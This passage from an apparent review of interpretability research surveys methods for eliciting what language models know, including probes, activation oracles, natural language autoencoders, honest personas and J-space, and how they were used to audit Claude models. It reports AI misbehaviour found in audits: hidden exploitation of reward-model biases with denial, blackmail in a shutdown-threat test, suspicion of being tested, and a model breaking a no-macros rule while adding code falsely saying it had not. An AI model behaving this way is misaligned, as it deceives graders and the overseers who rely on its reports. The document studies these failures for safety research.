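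Aijaz and colleagues found that for 91 to 98% of the unknown facts, models gave no right answer in eight attempts, and they conclude that there is no sizable store of facts that models know but won't state. Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a model could recognise but didn't write in 1,000 attempts. These findings are compatible, because eight failures show that a model can't easily produce a fact, and Aijaz and colleagues did not test whether the models would recognise the right answers.

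Knowing that a model is recalling something also doesn't establish that what it recalls is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that wrong answers based on learned associations have activations much like those of correct answers. Wrong answers without that basis form distinct clusters and are easy to detect. A widely repeated misconception would belong to the first group, so detection fails in the cases where a truth probe would be most useful.

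Much of the signal that probes find in activations reflects the model's ordinary confidence in its output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of this signal across 14 models. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to a combination of output measures raised the AUROC by 0.0016 and 0.0040 on one task, where the output measures were already nearly perfect, and by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. These gains could help filter out errors, but they don't suggest that the model has a lot of unstated knowledge.

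Confidence has several parts. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' stated confidence was a better predictor of whether they would later stand by an answer than of whether the answer was correct. In the paper's own conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a probe fitted after the first answer tracked whichever answer the model kept after the user replied. A probe trained to detect correctness can therefore track the model's commitment to an answer instead.

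### Correctness depends on the world

A more fundamental reason to expect limits on these probes is that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent. Suppose a model correctly names the mayor of a city, and the mayor resigns overnight. The same answer is now wrong, but the model's weights and its activations for the question have not changed, so no probe could detect the difference.

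A model can represent things that usually accompany correctness, such as how familiar the subject is, how strongly it associates the answer with the question, and how strongly it associates other answers with the question. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers will use whatever combination of these works best on its training questions. When the model has learned a falsehood from many consistent sources, all of them may indicate that the false answer is correct.

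ELK doesn't require a probe to detect errors like these, because even a perfect reporter of the model's knowledge would sometimes repeat the model's mistakes. Correctness is therefore the wrong target. A probe can also predict many of a model's mistakes, for example from how hard the questions are, without reporting anything the model knows.

### What a small gap means for ELK

If changing the threshold applied to the model's output closes the gap between a model's answers and a probe's results, the information was already in the output and the model wasn't concealing it. Overseers could have recovered it by adjusting that threshold, without access to the activations. Comparing a probe only with written answers therefore doesn't show that ELK methods have succeeded, or even that they were needed.

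Hidden knowledge may not be rare where it matters, as the SmartVault example shows. Suppose a model has the activation (t, h), where t is again its own verdict and h is the viewer's, each 1 for safe and −1 for gone. When asked whether the diamond is safe, it answers with a margin of h + 5. In every case that people can check, t and h are equal. The margin and a probe for t both have an AUROC of 1 in these cases, so the measured gap is zero, and moving the threshold to 5 makes every answer correct.

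Then a robber takes the diamond and fakes the picture, so t is −1 and h is 1. The corrected margin is 1, which means "safe". No threshold can separate this case from one where the diamond is safe, because the margin before the correction is 6 in both. The verdict is concealed in the full sense, though the model would have looked merely miscalibrated on every test that used checkable questions.

A large gap on checkable questions would show that the activations hold usable information that the margin lacks, but a probe fitted to those questions could still be reading h, so the gap would not settle the matter either.

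## Systems that read activations in words, and their use on deployed models

A linear probe tests for one property, which the experimenter sets by choosing the labels. Someone auditing a new model often doesn't know which properties to test for. A probe for flattery, for example, won't reveal that the model is editing its own test scores. Since 2024, researchers have therefore trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them or answer questions about them in ordinary sentences.

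These systems are much closer than a probe to the reporter that ARC imagined. Unlike a linear probe, they are also powerful enough to work out what a person would conclude. The test for each training signal, as for ARC's baseline, is therefore whether a system that only gave a human's view would score just as well.

### Answering questions about an activation

Pan and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, LatentQA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes LatentQA's training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. The target model first processes a "control prompt" that gives it a known attribute, such as a goal or a persona. A commercial language model writes the control prompt, the question and the answer. The researchers then fine-tune another model to produce the answer from the question and the target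 model's activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reprints an example in which a user tells an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks for a thought-provoking idea. The training question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions paradoxes and quantum mechanics.

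Anyone who had read the control prompt could give that answer, so an activation reader could fit the training data by reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from the text alone. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound and says it makes these systems hard to evaluate. In the SmartVault, such a reader would reconstruct the predicted video, which shows a diamond on its pedestal, and answer that the diamond is safe, so LatentQA's training signal fails the test.

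Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on more varied data. They added classification tasks and a task in which the reader predicts the text surrounding the activations, and each addition improved the results. The prediction task needs no labels, so it is easy to scale up, but it directly rewards text inversion.

In the main illustration, the model being examined plays the game Taboo and has to hint at the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle reads the model's activations and names both the game's goal and the secret word. Since "tree" never appears in the model's text, the oracle couldn't find the word just by reconstructing that text, but it could still guess the word from the hints, as a human player would.

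Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and reported two problems. Rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10%, and one oracle, when asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. They suspect that their simple training recipe made both problems worse, but they also point out that a question always gives an oracle material for a made-up answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without using the activation.

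### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start with two copies of the target model. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

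loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

where h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward to descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains the reasoning. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, but anyone can check how well the activation can be rebuilt from it.

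The researchers report the share of variance explained. They divide the loss by the activations' average squared distance from their mean, then subtract the result from 1. If the average squared distance is 0.5 and the loss is 0.15, the share is 0.7. The share is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

The loss doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled descriptions even as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both halves of the NLA on guesses by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads snippets of text and writes what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. This initial training alone explains 30 to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises that to between 60 and 80%. Reinforcement learning also includes a penalty for drifting from the verbaliser's earlier way of writing.

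The descriptions also became more informative during training, for example about a user's occupation. Some of these gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all these tests, so the tests can't show whether an NLA reads anything beyond that text.

Editing a description gives better evidence. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers and the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the NLA's descriptions of an activation in the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than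 when they added a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to answer with an odd number, so the description had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer. However, Opus's behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### What the reconstruction loss rewards

ARC objected to a very similar training signal in its 2022 contest, because the reporter and the AI it helps could develop a code between themselves. The SmartVault example shows how far this objection applies to NLAs.

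Suppose the activation is again (t, 3h), where t is the predictor's verdict on the diamond and h is the viewer's belief. Each is 1 half the time and −1 otherwise, and they agree in 95% of cases. If the description gives only h, the reconstructor can recover 3h exactly, and its best guess for t is 0.9h. The average loss is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The activations' average squared distance from their mean is 1 + 9 = 10, so the description explains 98.1% of the variance, compared with 100% for a description that gives both t and h.

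The loss therefore favours including the predictor's verdict, which is an improvement on training with human labels. But the advantage is only 1.9 percentage points, and actual NLAs leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. A verbaliser with limited space could easily omit t and use the words for something that matters more to the reconstruction.

The loss also doesn't depend on which words convey t. If the verbaliser wrote "the diamond is gone" whenever t was 1 and "the diamond is safe" whenever t was −1, the reconstructor could learn the reversed meanings and rebuild the activation just as well. The warm start ties the words to their usual meanings, but its descriptions come from a model given only the text, so it provides no examples of the right words for tampering that no reader of the text would notice.

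Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions hid messages in their phrasing by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes reduced the variance explained only slightly, so there is little sign of hidden messages. But the tests don't show whether the descriptions are true, because a false statement keeps its meaning when translated.

### False descriptions that work almost as well

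*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment close to the ELK test. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had an ordinary warm start. For the other's warm start, they had Claude write related but false statements about each text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts.

| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Claims that fit the text, before and after |
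|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

The NLA that began with false descriptions ended up reconstructing activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, but 99.3% of its claims about the text were wrong. Training for better reconstruction also made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less accurate. A low reconstruction loss is therefore poor evidence that a description is true.

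One reason may be that Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything else up. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, explained 67% of the variance. The false claims may also have been related to the text in ways the reconstructor could learn. In either case, most of a description can be wrong without raising the loss much.

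The same researchers found that training removes some kinds of falsehood. They added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. Reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. A false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training may not remove it.

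Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 is far more accurate. It was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of those naming a person or other entity, and 24% of those giving a detail. For instance, it described a passage about Korean history as citing a particular chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Despite its greater accuracy, this NLA explained only 61% of the variance, less than either Qwen NLA.

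Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this confabulation and suggest ways to handle it. They trust themes more than details, and they give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because recurring claims about the text are more often true. They also found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to settle individual cases. They use the descriptions to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other methods.

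The researchers derived these rules from claims they could check against the text. The rules are less helpful for distinguishing what a model believes from what a human viewer would believe. If a verbaliser consistently described what a person would believe about the diamond, that belief would be a theme, recur from token to token, and help the reconstruction, so it would satisfy the rules whether or not the model held it.

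### A second persona in the same model

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds an "honest persona" to the model itself instead of building a separate reader. The persona is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model answers the user. An auditor then switches it on and asks it to review the answer. The persona can use the model's internal state but can't affect what the user receives.

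To make the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a task with two system prompts. If the task is to give feedback on a user's essay, one prompt might be neutral and the other might tell the model to avoid upsetting the user. The target model responds under both prompts. Sonnet can compare the responses when it writes a review, which ends in "pass" or "fail". The adapter learns to produce this review.

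Dietz and colleagues recognise the risk of training a human simulator. They argue that if someone who saw only the answer could have written the reviews, the easiest strategy would be to imitate that reviewer, so they show Sonnet both versions. This helps, but it resembles ARC's idea of letting a trusted human operate the SmartVault and label the results. The persona could still imitate a better reviewer, one who is good at guessing which instructions produced an answer.

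They tested the persona on a copy of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, the copy adds countries' populations to answers where they are irrelevant. It was also trained to deny exploiting these biases. The table shows how often different reviewers caught answers that exploited a bias and cleared answers that didn't.

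| Reviewer | Caught | Cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model, without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| The persona, adapter off for the answer itself | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The persona averages 96% and the baseline 50%. Dietz and colleagues' summary compares the 96% with a baseline near 0%, but that lower figure is only the share of exploiting answers the baseline caught. The outside reader's 72.2% is a more useful comparison, because it shows how much someone untrained could tell from the text alone. That reader knew nothing about the biases, and someone with a list of them might do nearly as well as the persona just by reading the answers.

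The persona in effect had such a list. Its reviews often named the fictional study that described the biases, and when the researchers activated it in an empty conversation, it often listed several of them. The persona thus successfully revealed knowledge that the model had learned to deny. This is weaker evidence that it can report what the model was computing when it wrote a given answer, because the persona could recognise a bias in the text and remember what it was. In the last row of the table, the persona used the model's state from when the model wrote the answer, and its accuracy fell.

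On Qwen3-14B, the persona was more accurate than a linear probe on topics left out of training (90.6% against 81.0%). However, personas were very poor at detecting made-up statistics unless they had been trained on examples. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false. The persona would then have no knowledge to detect, but the low score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge was missing or the persona failed to detect it.

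### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The most convincing result concerned early versions of the model that sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, a user who mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They later found such examples, which confirmed the lead from the NLA without relying on any reading of activations.

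The researchers also examined a case in which Opus had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had already worked out 491 and relied on that. A different technique, which traces how internal features affect an output, supported this account. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The other technique didn't test this interpretation.

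The audit also looked for beliefs the model held about being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus declined to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In 7 of those 10, the model never said that it was being tested.

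Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It tended to fall when they rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a casual request about a laboratory result. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they steered the other way.

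All three checks came out as predicted, but an NLA that inferred its answer from the text, rather than from the model's own conclusion, would also pass the first two. Exam questions are recognizable from their wording, and a realistic rewrite makes them less so. The steering check is better because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers made the steering vector by comparing activations for a prompt that mentioned testing with activations for one that didn't, so the NLA may have been describing the vector they had added. That would show that it can detect such a vector when one is present.

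Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbaliser is less able to add its own inferences than a model that rereads the whole transcript, because it receives only one activation. They still call such inferences the most worrying limitation of their method. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of Opus has already learned the names and formats of many tests, so if an activation indicates a difficult chemistry question with four options, it could infer that the question comes from a benchmark even if the target model hadn't. They therefore don't treat a rate of 20% as a 20% belief, and use the measure only to compare one set of tests with another.

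In a later audit, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line of code to indicate that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's own text never mentioned. Anyone who read the code could see the false line, so the NLA contributed only an account of the motive.

### J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published another method from Anthropic in July 2026. It produces a list of words instead of a description, and no second model is involved. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to an activation affects the model's final-layer activations from that token onwards. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, then scored every word in the vocabulary with

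scores = W × (J × h)

where h is the activation and W is the model's usual final step for scoring the next word. (The full method also rescales J × h before the last multiplication.) The top words are those that the activation tends to make the model say, either now or later. Leaving out J gives the logit lens, which Cywiński and colleagues had used to look for secret words.

Each word therefore has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they tried to change its answer by replacing one concept with another. Replacing only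 the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest at the same strength.

This method does not learn to imitate human labels, and it has no verbaliser that could fabricate an explanation. It can still fail the ELK test, because the words a model is inclined to output may not match what it has inferred. If a predictor had learned to describe the diamond as a viewer would, the top word for a faked video could be "safe". If it represented the tampering through concepts that people have no words for, those concepts might not appear in the list.

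Single words are also easy to misread. Gurnee and colleagues examined a case from the Opus 4.6 audit in which the model silently corrected a tool's wrong result. The word "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything, which they attribute to the system prompt's description of tool calls as private. An auditor who saw only the word might have taken it for a plan to deceive. In another case, Opus couldn't find a bug it was looking for and decided to insert a fake one. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared before Opus had written any such word.

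Their best evidence comes from removing the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "experiment" from Sonnet 4.5's activations during the blackmail test. The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses, compared with none before. The model therefore used these directions, and its good behaviour depended partly on them. But in the large majority of responses it still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

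Gurnee and colleagues also tested a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even when the prompt asked for a banana bread recipe, and never appeared in those of a comparison model. Neither word appeared with the logit lens. But the researchers knew which two words to look for, and on some prompts most of the top 25 words were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". They also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without involving the J-space.

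### Asking a model about its own activations

If models could observe their own internal states, an auditor could ask them about those states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether they can in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), using concept injection. The experimenter adds the direction for a concept, such as "bread", to the model's activations and asks whether it notices an injected thought. The experimenter therefore knows the correct answer, which is rare in research on what models believe. Lindsey found that models sometimes detected the injection, but this ability was unreliable and depended heavily on context. According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026), Claude Opus detected about one injection in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

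In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated experiments of this kind on a wide range of models and reviewed a year of results. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller leaves open the possibility that the leading companies' models are different, but thinks researchers with access to those models have to show it.

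Even reliable detection would be only a small step towards ELK. A model that can name a concept someone added to its activations might still be unable to report a conclusion it reached by itself, or might withhold it. At a detection rate of one in five, an auditor also learns very little when a model reports nothing.

### Counting what an audit misses

Auditors can check the leads they find, but they can count what they missed only if they already know what there was to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew this for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained, like the models above, to exploit fictional biases in secret. They gave AI agents various tools and asked them to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. Agents given sparse autoencoders instead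 did no better than agents without them.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had its own memory of the fictional study and might have named it without finding it in the activations. But its output differed by layer, which suggests that the activations did matter. An NLA that read a layer just before the middle of the model produced terms related to reward-model bias, while NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not this common cause. The researchers also used the two-thirds depth for their Opus 4.6 NLA in the main evaluations. An auditor who had used that depth on Haiku could have missed the common cause completely.

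An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which also limits an audit's coverage. Running it on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

The blackmail test allows another check on the NLA measure, because Opus sometimes said openly that it suspected a test. The measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number containing such statements. This is partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement didn't mention a test. Nobody knows how many suspicions it missed when the model didn't state them.
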